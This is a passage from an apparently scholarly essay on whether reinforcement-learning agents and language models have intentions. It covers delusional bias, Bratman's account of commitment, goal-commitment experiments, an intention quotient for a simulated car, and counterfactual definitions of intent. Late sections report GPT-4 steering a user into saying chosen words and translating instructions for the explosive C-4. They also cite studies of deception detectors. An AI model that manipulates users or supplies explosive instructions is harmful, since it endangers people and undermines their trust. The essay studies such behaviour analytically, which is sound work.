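A program can also overestimate an action even when every situation it considers is real and reachable. Tyler Lu, Dale Schuurmans and Craig Boutilier called this error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018). It affects Q-learning, the method the cleaning robot used to learn its values. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. An agent can do this if it stores a separate number for every action in every state. Most real problems have too many states for that, so the agent calculates its values from a formula or a network with a limited number of adjustable settings. Some combinations of choices may then be impossible, because no settings would produce them all.

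Suppose a delivery robot comes to two junctions. At the first, turning right earns 4 and ends the trip, while turning left leads to the second. There, turning right earns 10 and turning left earns nothing. The robot's formula for estimating action values is so simple that it always ranks the same direction higher at both junctions. Without discounting, the best action at the second junction is worth 10, so Q-learning pushes the value of turning left at the first junction towards 10. But the robot would have to turn left and then right to earn 10, and it can't follow that policy. Its only two policies, always left and always right, earn 0 and 4.

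People make similar mistakes. A man may go to the tavern because one drink with friends followed by an early night would be pleasant. He can have one drink, and he can go home early, but if he never stops at one drink once he has started, he shouldn't count on doing both. His mistake is about what he will do later, not about the tavern or the drink.

Lu and colleagues show that delusional bias can lead Q-learning to a poor policy or keep its values from settling, and that more exploration doesn't fix it. Their remedy is to record which choices each value depends on, and to combine values only when a single available policy could make all of those choices. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator is less open to this error because it estimates how long the agent will take under the policy the agent follows, without assuming the best possible choice at each step.

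### A wish or a mistaken intention

An agent that judges an outcome out of reach can at most wish for it, even if the judgement is wrong. If the outcome is out of reach but the agent doesn't judge it to be, the agent may pursue it, and any intention it has to bring the outcome about rests on a mistake.

| | The agent judges the outcome out of reach | The agent does not judge it out of reach |
|---|---|---|
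| **The outcome is within reach** | Mistaken wish: the helpless dog and relief from the shock | Well-founded intention: a dog that jumps the barrier |
| **The outcome is out of reach** | Well-founded wish: the robot that knows the room is sealed | Mistaken intention: the robot that drives at an invented door |

The dog belongs in the top left only if it judges that nothing it does will help, as the original theory of helplessness says. If passivity is instead an unlearned response, the dog may have no view about jumping. It still wants the shock to stop, but we then have no evidence that it believes it can't stop it.

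A planner without an evaluator heads for its target without estimating its chances of reaching it. Grice would probably deny that it intends to get there, since it doesn't believe that it will. It does meet Anscombe's weaker condition, which rules out only an agent that accepts that it will fail. But that alone is weak grounds for attributing an intention, because a thermostat meets the condition too. The case is stronger for a planner whose evaluator wrongly approves the target, because that planner has estimated its chances and would have given up the target if the estimate had been low.

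Experience can correct a mistaken intention more easily than a mistaken wish. The robot that drives at a nonexistent door hits the wall, so it gets evidence against its plan if its training method records the failure. The dog that sits still gets no evidence that jumping would have worked.

An evaluator can reject a target without changing how much the planner would value being there. The robot may still rate the sealed room at 100 after it has stopped driving at the wall, and it would head for the room again if a builder put in a real door. On an action-based theory of desire, the robot's mistaken intention has become a wish. Calling it a wish is less plausible when the target is something like a game with no agent in it. The network may also give a high value to an image of that game, but no change in the agent's powers would ever lead it to act on that value.

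## Travellers between two equal destinations: intention as commitment

The planners with unreachable targets kept or dropped a target according to how likely they thought they were to reach it. People also keep to a target because they have already chosen it. The woman who wants to spend Saturday both at the coast and at home may find the two equally attractive and still settle on the coast by Wednesday. She then intends to go to the coast, although she wants to go no more than she wants to stay home. Bratman takes this ability to settle on one of two equally attractive options as a reason to think that an intention isn't just the strongest desire.

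Once she has decided where to go, she has to work out how to get there, so she looks up trains. She turns down lunch with a neighbour, though she would enjoy it, because she can't do both. She doesn't reconsider her choice whenever the forecast changes slightly. Bratman thinks people settle things in advance because this lets them coordinate what they do at different times and with other people. A plan serves this purpose only if the person could carry out all of it, so he holds that a rational person's intentions must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs.

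These marks also separate what a person intends from what she merely expects. Bratman imagines a runner who knows that a marathon will wear down his shoes. The runner has to work out how to reach the track by nine, but he doesn't look for ways to wear down his shoes, so he doesn't intend to wear them down. The action value of running combines the pleasure of the race and the loss of the shoes into one total, so we can't tell from it which of them he was aiming at.

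### A player with two targets

Bratman's best-known example is a video game in which a player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and the player doubts that he will succeed, but if he hits the target through skill, he hits it intentionally. He is ambidextrous, so he next plays two such games at once, one with each hand. In the final version, the player knows that the two games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He earns a reward for hitting either target alone.

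It can still make sense to try for both. Suppose that each shot has a 30 per cent chance of being on target, that both would land at the same moment, and that a hit is worth 10. Playing one game is worth 3. If he plays both, the chance that exactly one shot is on target is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so playing both is worth 4.2. (A player with a 70 per cent chance on each shot should stick to one game, which would be worth 7 to him, while both together would still be worth only 4.2.)

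Now suppose he plays both and hits target 1. He did so intentionally, since he was trying to hit it and succeeded through skill. According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, so the player must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended that too. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so his intentions were inconsistent and he was irrational. Bratman thinks this is plainly wrong, because the player's strategy was sensible. He concludes that the player intended neither hit but something weaker, such as to try for each target, and that he hit target 1 intentionally while carrying out that weaker intention.

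A defender of the Simple View could say that only intentions about the future have to be consistent. Bratman answers that the player may have planned his games that morning as part of his day, and that it would be odd if the requirement lapsed when he began to play. A defender could also say that all the player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. That would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together. But in Bratman's example he aims at each target separately, and he stops trying to hit target 1 when he sees that he has hit it.

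Some philosophers reply that the player should intend both hits, because aiming at both gives him the best chance of the reward. Bratman answers that he needs only to try for both. Trying to do something is usually a sign of intending to do it, but here the two would affect the player's other plans differently. If he intended to hit target 1, he would have to stop shooting at target 2, because a second accurate shot would shut down the machines. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* agrees that there are reasons to think the Simple View false, but finds this argument inconclusive. It uses a special kind of example to cast doubt on a widely accepted principle about rational intentions.

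An agent that maximises action values can handle the linked games without settling any of this. Playing both is worth 4.2 and playing one is worth 3, so it plays both. Bratman also allows that the player may will both hits, because his argument doesn't require volitions to be consistent in the way intentions must be. So Rehn can still call action values the will. But if Bratman is right, such a will lacks the consistency that makes intentions useful for planning.

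### Two restaurants on a grid

Bratman relies on judgements about imagined cases, while Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, looked for commitment in people's behaviour. Participants used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment. The researchers also gave the same maps to a program that calculated action values from the distances and chose among actions with a softmax, so it usually took the best move.

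In the first experiment, each of 50 students played ten rounds, starting at equal distances from the two restaurants. They knew that on any step there was a 10 per cent chance that the figure would drift to a neighbouring square. In the last round, the experimenters controlled the drift. When a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, they pushed the figure the opposite way, so that the other restaurant was now closer. None of the students suspected that the push was deliberate. Thirty-five of the 50 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, whereas the program never did in 50 runs.

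In the first nine rounds, people reached the restaurant they had first headed for 96 per cent of the time and the program 92 per cent, because it was usually still the closer one. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show commitment. The informative rounds are those in which random drifts left the two restaurants equally far away. In these, people kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 rounds and the program in 26 of 52.

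Cheng and colleagues called a second sign of commitment "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Twenty new participants came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other, which was just as short, kept both within reach. When the crossroads came after four steps, people mostly took the path that closed off one restaurant, but when it came at the start, they showed no reliable preference. In an online repetition with 31 people, the preference after four steps was weaker but still clear, and at the start only 34 per cent took the path that closed off a restaurant. Another 30 people saw almost the same maps, with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths kept both restaurants within reach. They had no preference, which makes it unlikely that people in the earlier experiments just liked the look of one path.

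In the last experiment, which resembled Pac-Man, twenty people collected dots, with two on the screen at any time. Whenever a player reached one, it disappeared and a new one appeared elsewhere. If people choose their next dot while still on the way to the current one, they should favour the dot that was already there. The players favoured it only slightly. When the two dots were equally far away, they also set off towards the older one about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards the new one.

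| Situation | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed closer to the other restaurant | 70% kept to their first choice | 0% |
| Pushed back to a square equally far from both | 95% kept to their first choice | 55% |
| Crossroads after four steps, in the laboratory | 86% took the path to one restaurant | No preference |
| Crossroads after four steps, online | 64% took the path to one restaurant | No preference |
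| Old and new dots equally far away | About 57% chose the old dot | No preference |

The program's results are no surprise, since two equally short paths have equal action values, and Cheng and colleagues used it partly to check that their maps were balanced. Some of the human results are stronger evidence than others. A student who had just pressed the right arrow may have pressed it again out of inertia. People had more time to find a route to the older dot, whether or not they had decided to go there. The crossroads results are the best evidence, because neither inertia nor extra time explains a preference that appears after a few steps and disappears when both paths stay open.

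Later studies have found similar persistence in other tasks. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, people collected seafood and were paid only for a full net, so they had to stay with one kind for many trials. They stayed with their choice longer than was optimal, given what was already in the net and what offers were likely to come. *Building momentum* also reports too much persistence, and suggests that people judge a goal's future value by its momentum. In simulations, this shortcut lost little reward when a goal's prospects changed gradually. In *The development of commitment*, a study of 50 Chinese children aged five and six, only the six-year-olds kept to partly formed plans.

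### Why the program turns round

The students and the program differ in what they carry over from one step to the next. Suppose reaching either restaurant is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The program is five steps from restaurant A, on its right, and five steps from restaurant B, on its left. Ignoring possible drifts, it calculates as follows.

1. A step towards A is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and so is a step towards B. The program picks A at random.
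2. A push moves it one square to the left instead. It is now six steps from A and four from B.
3. It calculates again from the new square. A step towards A is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and a step towards B is worth 10 − 4 = 6.
4. It goes to B.

The first step has no influence on the third. The program's state is its position, and the value equation uses only the current state and what may follow from it. A program that had started on that square, or had arrived there on its way to B, would calculate the same values, 4 and 6.

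If nothing pushes the program, it looks as committed as any person. Its first step towards A leaves it four steps from A and six from B, so it goes on to A. Its position records its choice, and the push erased that record. Some models of human movement use position in a similar way. In *Embodied decisions as active inference*, a simulated hand reaches for one of two targets, and its movement so far counts as evidence about which target to choose. In 100 trials at each distance, the hand switched targets 29 times when they were close together, 20 times at a medium distance and 8 times when they were far apart. People also switch less often when the targets are further apart.

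### Building commitment into the agent

A designer who wants the program to keep to its choice can add a penalty for switching targets. The program must then store its current target as part of its state, because otherwise it couldn't detect a switch. If the penalty is 3, then after the push, continuing to A is still worth 4 but switching to B is worth 6 − 3 = 3, so the program continues to A.

This cost could represent something real, because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, changing a goal takes mental effort and a new plan requires new calculations. They doubt that this explains everything, since finding a route across an empty grid takes little effort. They cite a study in which adults and young children chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Most stuck to their choice even when it turned out to be the more costly one and switching took almost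 no thought.

Reinforcement learning also has a standard device for commitment, the option, which is an action that extends over many steps. It has a rule about where the agent may start it, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. Under the option "go to A", the agent might step towards A until it arrives. The program compares the options for the two destinations once, finds that both are worth 5, and picks A. After the push it takes the six steps to A without comparing again. Designers can also let an agent break off an option whenever another has a higher estimated value. If the program may do this at every step without penalty, it turns round just as before.

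The third possibility is that the agent stores a goal. The goal-conditioned values introduced earlier give the value of each action for every goal the agent might have. An agent that stores A as its goal uses only the values for A, and a push doesn't change which goal it has stored. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013), the agent first calculates the values of the branches of a decision tree, then commits to the best plan as its intention.

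If any of these agents has an intention, it seems to lie in what the designer added. Two robots on the same square could have identical tables of goal-conditioned values but be heading for different restaurants, because one has stored A as its target and the other has stored B. Any difference in their intentions therefore can't come from the values. With a switching cost, the intention does appear in the action values, since the robot heading for A now gives a higher value to continuing towards A, but only because the stored target is part of its state. The table also has a row for a robot on the same square that is heading for B, and the stored target determines which row applies.

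Storing a target may not be enough for an intention, since a clockwork car also keeps going in the direction someone pointed it. On Bratman's account, the robot would also have to look for ways of reaching its goal and reject other goals that conflict with it. A robot that follows a fixed option to A doesn't need to look for a way there. One that stores the goal, searches for a route, finds a new one when a road is closed, and refuses a cleaning job that would make it late comes much closer to having an intention. *For a science of layered mechanisms* disagrees with Bratman that this requires a separate kind of mental state. It treats an intention as a goal that has passed certain checks, including that it isn't impossible and that achieving it is up to the agent. This seems reasonable for the robot, whose stored goal may differ from its other goals only in how the robot uses it, but the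 intention would still not be part of the action values.

Bratman points out that anyone who builds intentions out of volitions by adding a disposition to keep them consistent must explain why the agent should protect this volition and not others. The designer of a switching cost faces a similar question, because the value of 3 looks arbitrary. One answer is that commitment leads to better results in the long run. Mintoff (2022), in *How can intentions make actions rational*, quotes David Gauthier's view that it can be rational to commit oneself to an action that won't be the best one when the time comes, provided one expects to do better by acting on the commitment than one would have done without making any.

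A traveller who has arranged to meet a friend at A has a good reason to continue there after a push. An ordinary action value can reflect this reason, since dinner alone at B is worth less to her. But her friend is waiting at A only because he expects her to do what she said. If she were known to recalculate at every corner, he might not have come. So even an agent that cares only about outcomes may benefit from a habit of not reconsidering everything. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people carry this habit over into situations where nobody is watching. They report that in a follow-up experiment, people kept to their first choice more strongly when an observer was present.

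Self-binding is harder to build into a program than persistence. Cheng and colleagues note that a program that picked a restaurant at random and stuck to it would persist after a push, but would have no reason to avoid the path that kept both restaurants within reach. It would have one if it could predict that it might change its mind. Suppose that both paths take five steps, but on the open path there is a 10 per cent chance that the program will change its mind and waste two steps. If the closed path is worth 5, the open path is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. A traveller who hasn't yet chosen has no commitment to protect and may prefer to keep both restaurants available, as people did when the crossroads came at the start. Action values can therefore help explain self-binding, but only in an agent that already has a commitment it might abandon.

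### Goals that end in success or impossibility

The options and stored goals above need a rule for when to stop. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, proposed one in 1990 that became a standard reference for logical theories of artificial agents. Their basic notion is a persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition, an agent has a persistent goal that p if three things are true:

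- it has chosen that p will come true later
- it believes that p isn't true yet
- it won't give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An intention is a persistent goal in which the agent is committed to bringing p about through its own action and to knowing what it is doing when it acts. A spectator's commitment to an athlete's victory is not an intention, because the athlete has to bring it about.

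Under the definition, the agent may not give up its goal earlier, and another assumption in the theory explains why it must give it up then. Every future that fits the agent's choices must be one it believes possible. If the traveller learns that restaurant A has closed for good, none of the futures she believes possible includes dinner there, so she can no longer have it as a goal. The same assumption rules out intending to do what one already believes impossible, such as living forever.

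Taken literally, the rule makes agents too stubborn. A traveller who believes A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being open would have to keep going, even if B were next door. The people in the Pac-Man game were more flexible. When the older dot was five steps further away than the new one, they went to it in only 17 per cent of cases. They chose the new dot even less often, in 4 per cent of cases, when it was five steps further away than the older one, so they had some commitment to the older dot but gave it up when the extra distance grew. Cohen and Levesque can allow for some of this, because they let an agent hold a goal relative to other goals and beliefs. Someone who wants the older dot only as a quick way to score can drop it once it is no longer quick.

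Munindar Singh found a different fault, that in the original theory an agent's persistent goal could be guaranteed to come true even if the agent did nothing about it. Creel and colleagues repair this by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever. That is sensible, but it shows that keeping a goal and acting on it are separate requirements.

The rule depends on what the agent believes, so a helpless dog that thinks nothing it does will stop the shock can't have stopping the shock as a persistent goal, however much it wants relief.

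An agent can give up a persistent goal and still want the outcome, but the definition doesn't require it to. A robot that stored only its current goals would stop wanting to enter the sealed room as soon as it learned there was no way in, and it would have no reason to adopt the goal again if a builder opened the wall.

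## A simulated car that hits a pedestrian: tests of intention for trained agents

An engineer can find out which restaurant a robot is heading for by looking up its stored target, but most trained agents store no target. An agent's intentions matter when it does harm, because the law generally punishes intentional harm more severely than reckless or negligent harm, and some offences, such as fraud, require an intention. Several researchers have therefore proposed ways to infer an agent's intentions from what it does and what it would do in other circumstances.

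### The intention quotient

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk on a slippery road. A pedestrian hidden by a parked truck started to cross, and the car hit the pedestrian. At every step the car could brake, accelerate or coast. The researchers wanted to know whether it had been driving towards a collision.

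Their measure uses three probabilities of a collision from the car's current state. P_car is the probability if the car follows its own policy. P_max is the probability under the policy most likely to cause a collision, and P_min the probability under the policy least likely to cause one. The intention quotient is

(P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The score is 1 if the car does everything it can to hit the pedestrian and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid the pedestrian. The denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the car's driving can affect the outcome.

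Suppose that on a dry stretch of road the most careful driving leads to a collision 10 per cent of the time, the most aggressive 60 per cent and the car's own 50 per cent. The quotient is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the agency is 0.5. The car then reaches a patch of ice, where these figures are 80, 90 and 81 per cent. The quotient there is only 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, but the agency is also 0.1, so the low quotient is weak evidence about the car. To judge a whole drive, the researchers average the quotients, weighting each by its agency. Here that gives (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.6, or about 0.68.

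The result depends on which policies count as available. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that stays parked can't hit anyone. If parking were allowed on the dry road, P_min would be 0. A driver with a 10 per cent chance of a collision, the lowest possible under normal driving, would then have a quotient of 0.17 instead of 0.

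For the drive that ended in the collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the average agency 0.18. The researchers had decided to count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the agency was at least 0.5, so they had too little evidence for a verdict. They then varied where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. The car still hit the pedestrian in each new scenario, but it often had more opportunity to avoid the collision. After 20 scenarios, the average agency had reached about 0.5 and the quotient was about 0.85, which they counted as evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally.

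They also tested two other drivers in the same way. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, describes how each driver worked.

| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile: hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Reckless: ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
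| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The verdicts match the designs, but this doesn't show that the method works on a trained agent. According to a footnote in the thesis, Cano Córdoba programmed the hostile driver by hand and made up the drive that ended in the collision. A better test, suggested in the thesis, would be to compare the quotient with people's judgements of different drivers. The method also requires an accurate model of the street and a policy that the investigator can evaluate in every relevant state, and neither may be available for a car controlled by a neural network.

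### When driving makes no difference

If every policy leads to a collision with the same probability, the quotient is 0/0, which is undefined. The agency is 0, so the verdict is that there isn't enough evidence, and the moment has no weight in the average for the drive. This is reasonable, since a hostile driver and a cautious one would slide across a sheet of ice in the same way. But it means that the quotient can't detect a desire to hit or avoid the pedestrian when the driver has no way of affecting what happens.

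The goal may also become infeasible during the drive, for example because the pedestrian has reached the far pavement. The thesis allows for this by defining an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some moment on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. Once P_max has fallen below a small threshold, such as 0.05, the way the car drives no longer counts against its commitment. Cohen and Levesque similarly let an agent drop a goal it believes impossible.

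Taken literally, this definition counts every car that hits a pedestrian as committed to doing so, even the cautious driver. It allows the chosen moment to be the moment of impact, when a collision is certain and the condition on the quotient no longer applies. One could repair this by requiring that the outcome was still open for some time after the chosen moment.

### A misread sign and a late courier

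The quotient compares what the agent does with what would really happen, not with what the agent believes would happen. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that mistakes the 30 on speed-limit signs for an 80. It speeds up wherever the limit is 30, so by this measure there is evidence that it breaks the limit intentionally, although it is trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba defends this result by arguing that other road users face the same danger either way. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't show that the car meant to speed.

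A second difficulty arises even if the agent knows all the facts. Suppose a late courier drives as fast as possible, and no other way of driving makes a collision more likely. The courier's quotient for hitting a pedestrian is 1, the same as for someone trying to run the pedestrian over. Yet the courier isn't trying to hit anyone, any more than Bratman's marathon runner is trying to wear down his shoes. To tell an intended effect from a side effect, we need to know why the agent acted.

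### If the outcome were certain anyway

One way to find out why someone did something is to ask whether they would still have done it if it had made no difference to a particular result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, made this idea precise for agents that maximise expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how good a result is for the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected whether that outcome occurred.

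Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed this into a definition of what an agent intends to cause. Suppose an agent does a when it could have done b. It intends to cause outcome o if b would have been at least as good for it with o guaranteed:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of b with o guaranteed

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the insurance money at 100, the loss of his garage at −20, and the loss of Alice's car at 0. Burning the garage is then worth 80 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and Bob wouldn't burn it, so he intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be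 worth 0 and he would still burn it, so destroying the car is only a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The same comparison separates two versions of the trolley problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If each death counts as −1, diverting the trolley is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. If the man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −6 and diverting would still be better, so whoever diverts the trolley doesn't intend his death. In the other version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. If the trolley were going to hit him anyway, the five would be saved without diverting it, so doing nothing would also be worth −1. Whoever diverts the trolley in this version therefore intends to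 hit him, as a means of saving the five.

An agent may also have several reasons, none of which is decisive. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose these are worth 5, 4 and 3 to her and the donation costs 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were guaranteed any one of these benefits without giving, keeping the money would still be worse than giving it, but any two would make keeping it better, since even the two smallest add up to 7. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of outcomes. They count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that, when guaranteed, makes the alternative at least as good, but would not if any outcome were removed from the set. All three benefits count as intended. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives but doesn't care about, does not, because removing it from a set makes no difference.

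The definition also rules out intending what one can't influence. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app that earns utility whenever its user keeps watching, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The app doesn't intend the user to "watch" while asleep, because this would happen whatever it showed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had also required that a particular intended outcome be the best one possible. Ward and colleagues point out that if the sleeping user is the app's best possible outcome, this requirement makes it the only outcome the app intends.

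### Coins, aspirin and bananas

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version, which depends only on whether the agent changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions give the same answer for an agent that always adopts the best policy for its circumstances and prefers the alternative when two policies are equally good. For other agents, the behavioural version can be too broad. A thermostat turns off the heating when something else warms the room, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very wide range of systems, and think it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

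Ward and colleagues first applied it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects a coin while avoiding enemies. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer went to the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin. They admit that they could not check every set of outcomes that might include the coin. Strictly, the first result shows only that getting the coin was not enough to explain the agent's policy.

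Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

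In another test, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It simply agreed if the user had already mentioned a banana, but went on hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It tried to get the user to say "monkey" and, once the user had, moved on to "banana". So it intended to make the user say "monkey" as a means to making them say "banana".

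The test gave a stranger result for GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to teach the user how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4. It would then be like a man who, on his way to murder his uncle, runs over a pedestrian without realising it is his uncle, and so doesn't kill him intentionally. Or GPT-4 may have known from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user.

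The extra sentence guaranteed the outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 new information. In Bob's case, we can guarantee the insurance money and keep everything else the same, but an experimenter can usually guarantee something for a language model only by adding words to its prompt. A useful control would name C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would explain the refusal, and we would learn nothing about its intention from the test. Ward and colleagues present these conversations as demonstrations and don't report how often GPT-4 gives the same answers when asked again.

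Later work has not settled how to identify a language model's intentions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can guess most animals' drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. This is Bennett's problem with reading animal minds, except that with a rat we at least know it likes food. In ordinary conversation, a model also has no actions separate from its words, so if it contradicts itself, we can't use its actions to tell which statement it believes.

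One response is to study the agent's beliefs as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses whether an agent pursues a goal sensibly given its internal picture of its surroundings, which may be wrong. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the algorithm's design, so that an outcome is intentional if the developers structured the algorithm as they did in order to cause it. That is useful for regulating developers, but it identifies their intentions rather than the trained agent's.

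### A legal definition without a plan

In 1990, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff defined intention without mentioning planning. Under his definition, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a model-free agent can plausibly meet these conditions. "System 1" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.

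A reward for an outcome is some evidence that the trained agent wants that outcome, but we still have to check what the agent learned to pursue. Suppose someone trains a model-free driver by rewarding it for hitting pedestrians, and it learns to accelerate at crosswalks. Ashton and Franklin would say that it plausibly wants to hit pedestrians, because its reward function favours doing so. But the first CoinRun agent received its reward for getting the coin, and it learned to go to the end of the level instead.

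The belief condition is harder to meet. During training, accelerating led to more collisions than braking did, so the driver became more likely to accelerate. Ashton and Franklin suggest that this could count as believing that accelerating may cause a collision, but add, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far." The driver has no model, so it can't predict what accelerating will do. Their doubt seems justified, because a value of 6 for accelerating, like the cleaning robot's 4.5 for driving to the room, doesn't show how likely any outcome is or refer to a pedestrian. A model-free agent with goal-conditioned values more plausibly has the belief. If its value for accelerating with a collision as the goal is 0.6, it has an estimate of how likely accelerating is to cause one, even though it never plans.

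Whether the driver acts because of the belief depends on what "because" means. Its experience of collisions explains why it accelerates now, and Ashton and Franklin think this may be enough. But an agent's history can explain an action that doesn't serve anything the agent now wants. The overtrained rat presses the lever because pressing used to bring food, and it keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food.

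Ashton and Franklin also point out that people act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. They draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who thinks an action can be intentional without slow, deliberate thought, provided that the person once consciously formed a relevant intention, even if long ago. Someone who drives to work without thinking about it once decided to take the job and learned the route. The model-free driver never made such a decision, so the comparison with habit supports its having an intention only if we drop Schlosser's condition.

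Duff offers another test, which doesn't require us to find a belief. An agent intends an effect if she would consider the action a failure without it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent with a value function could meet a version of this test based on disappointment. They don't develop the idea, but a negative prediction error is an obvious candidate for measuring disappointment. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the value of the situation drops sharply for the hostile driver but not for the late courier, so the test correctly treats the courier's collision as a side effect.

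An agent can be disappointed without having failed. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice and would get an extra 5 from the loss of her car. If the car survives the fire, his reward is 5 less than he expected, so he is disappointed, but he still has his insurance money, so the fire was hardly a failure. On Ward and colleagues' definition, he didn't intend to destroy the car, because the insurance alone explains why he lit the fire. He wanted the car destroyed and believed the fire would destroy it, but he didn't act because of that belief, so he doesn't meet Duff's third condition. A further problem is that an agent may no longer compute prediction errors once its designer has switched off learning.

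Ashton and Franklin conclude that model-free agents can perhaps be called intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. If so, two drivers with identical stored values could have different intentions. One might have learned to accelerate at crosswalks because hitting pedestrians brought a reward, and the other because its reward depended on its time from one crosswalk to the next. An investigator would then need the training records to tell their intentions apart.

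### Reading intentions from action values

An investigator can't calculate the intention quotient from the car's action values alone. They show which action a greedy car takes in each state, but she also needs a model of the car, the road and the pedestrian to work out how likely its driving is to cause a collision. The probabilities in the quotient are also state values, but for a reward the investigator has made up. If a collision brings a reward of 1 and ends the drive, and nothing else brings any reward, then without discounting P_car is the value of the car's state under its own policy and P_max is its value under the best policy. The car's own action values may be for an entirely different reward.

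Ward and colleagues' definition also needs more than the agent's action values. Suppose Dan, who has no insurance, burns down his garage to destroy the car of a neighbour he hates. Destroying the car is worth 100 to him, and losing the garage is worth −20, as it is to Bob. Both men value lighting the fire at 80 and leaving the garage alone at 0, but Bob intends to get the insurance money and Dan intends to destroy the car.

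The values of later states could show the difference. If the insurer refuses to pay, the value of Bob's situation drops by 100 while Dan's stays the same. If the neighbour's car survives, the reverse happens. Duff's test of failure can use these values without a model, as long as the agent's states record whether the money arrived and what happened to the car.

But to apply Ward and colleagues' definition to Bob, we need the value of having the insurance money while the garage is still standing. Insurers don't pay for garages that haven't burned down, so a model-free Bob would never have been in that state, and his table would still hold the initial value for it. A model-based Bob could calculate that the state is worth 100, and so could an investigator who knew his rewards.

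## Networks with and without action values: game players and language models

An investigator can read Bob's intentions from the values of later states only if Bob has such values. The cleaning robot keeps its values in a table, where anyone can look them up. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning today are neural networks that output a choice of action but no estimate of its value.

### Numbers that end the evaluation

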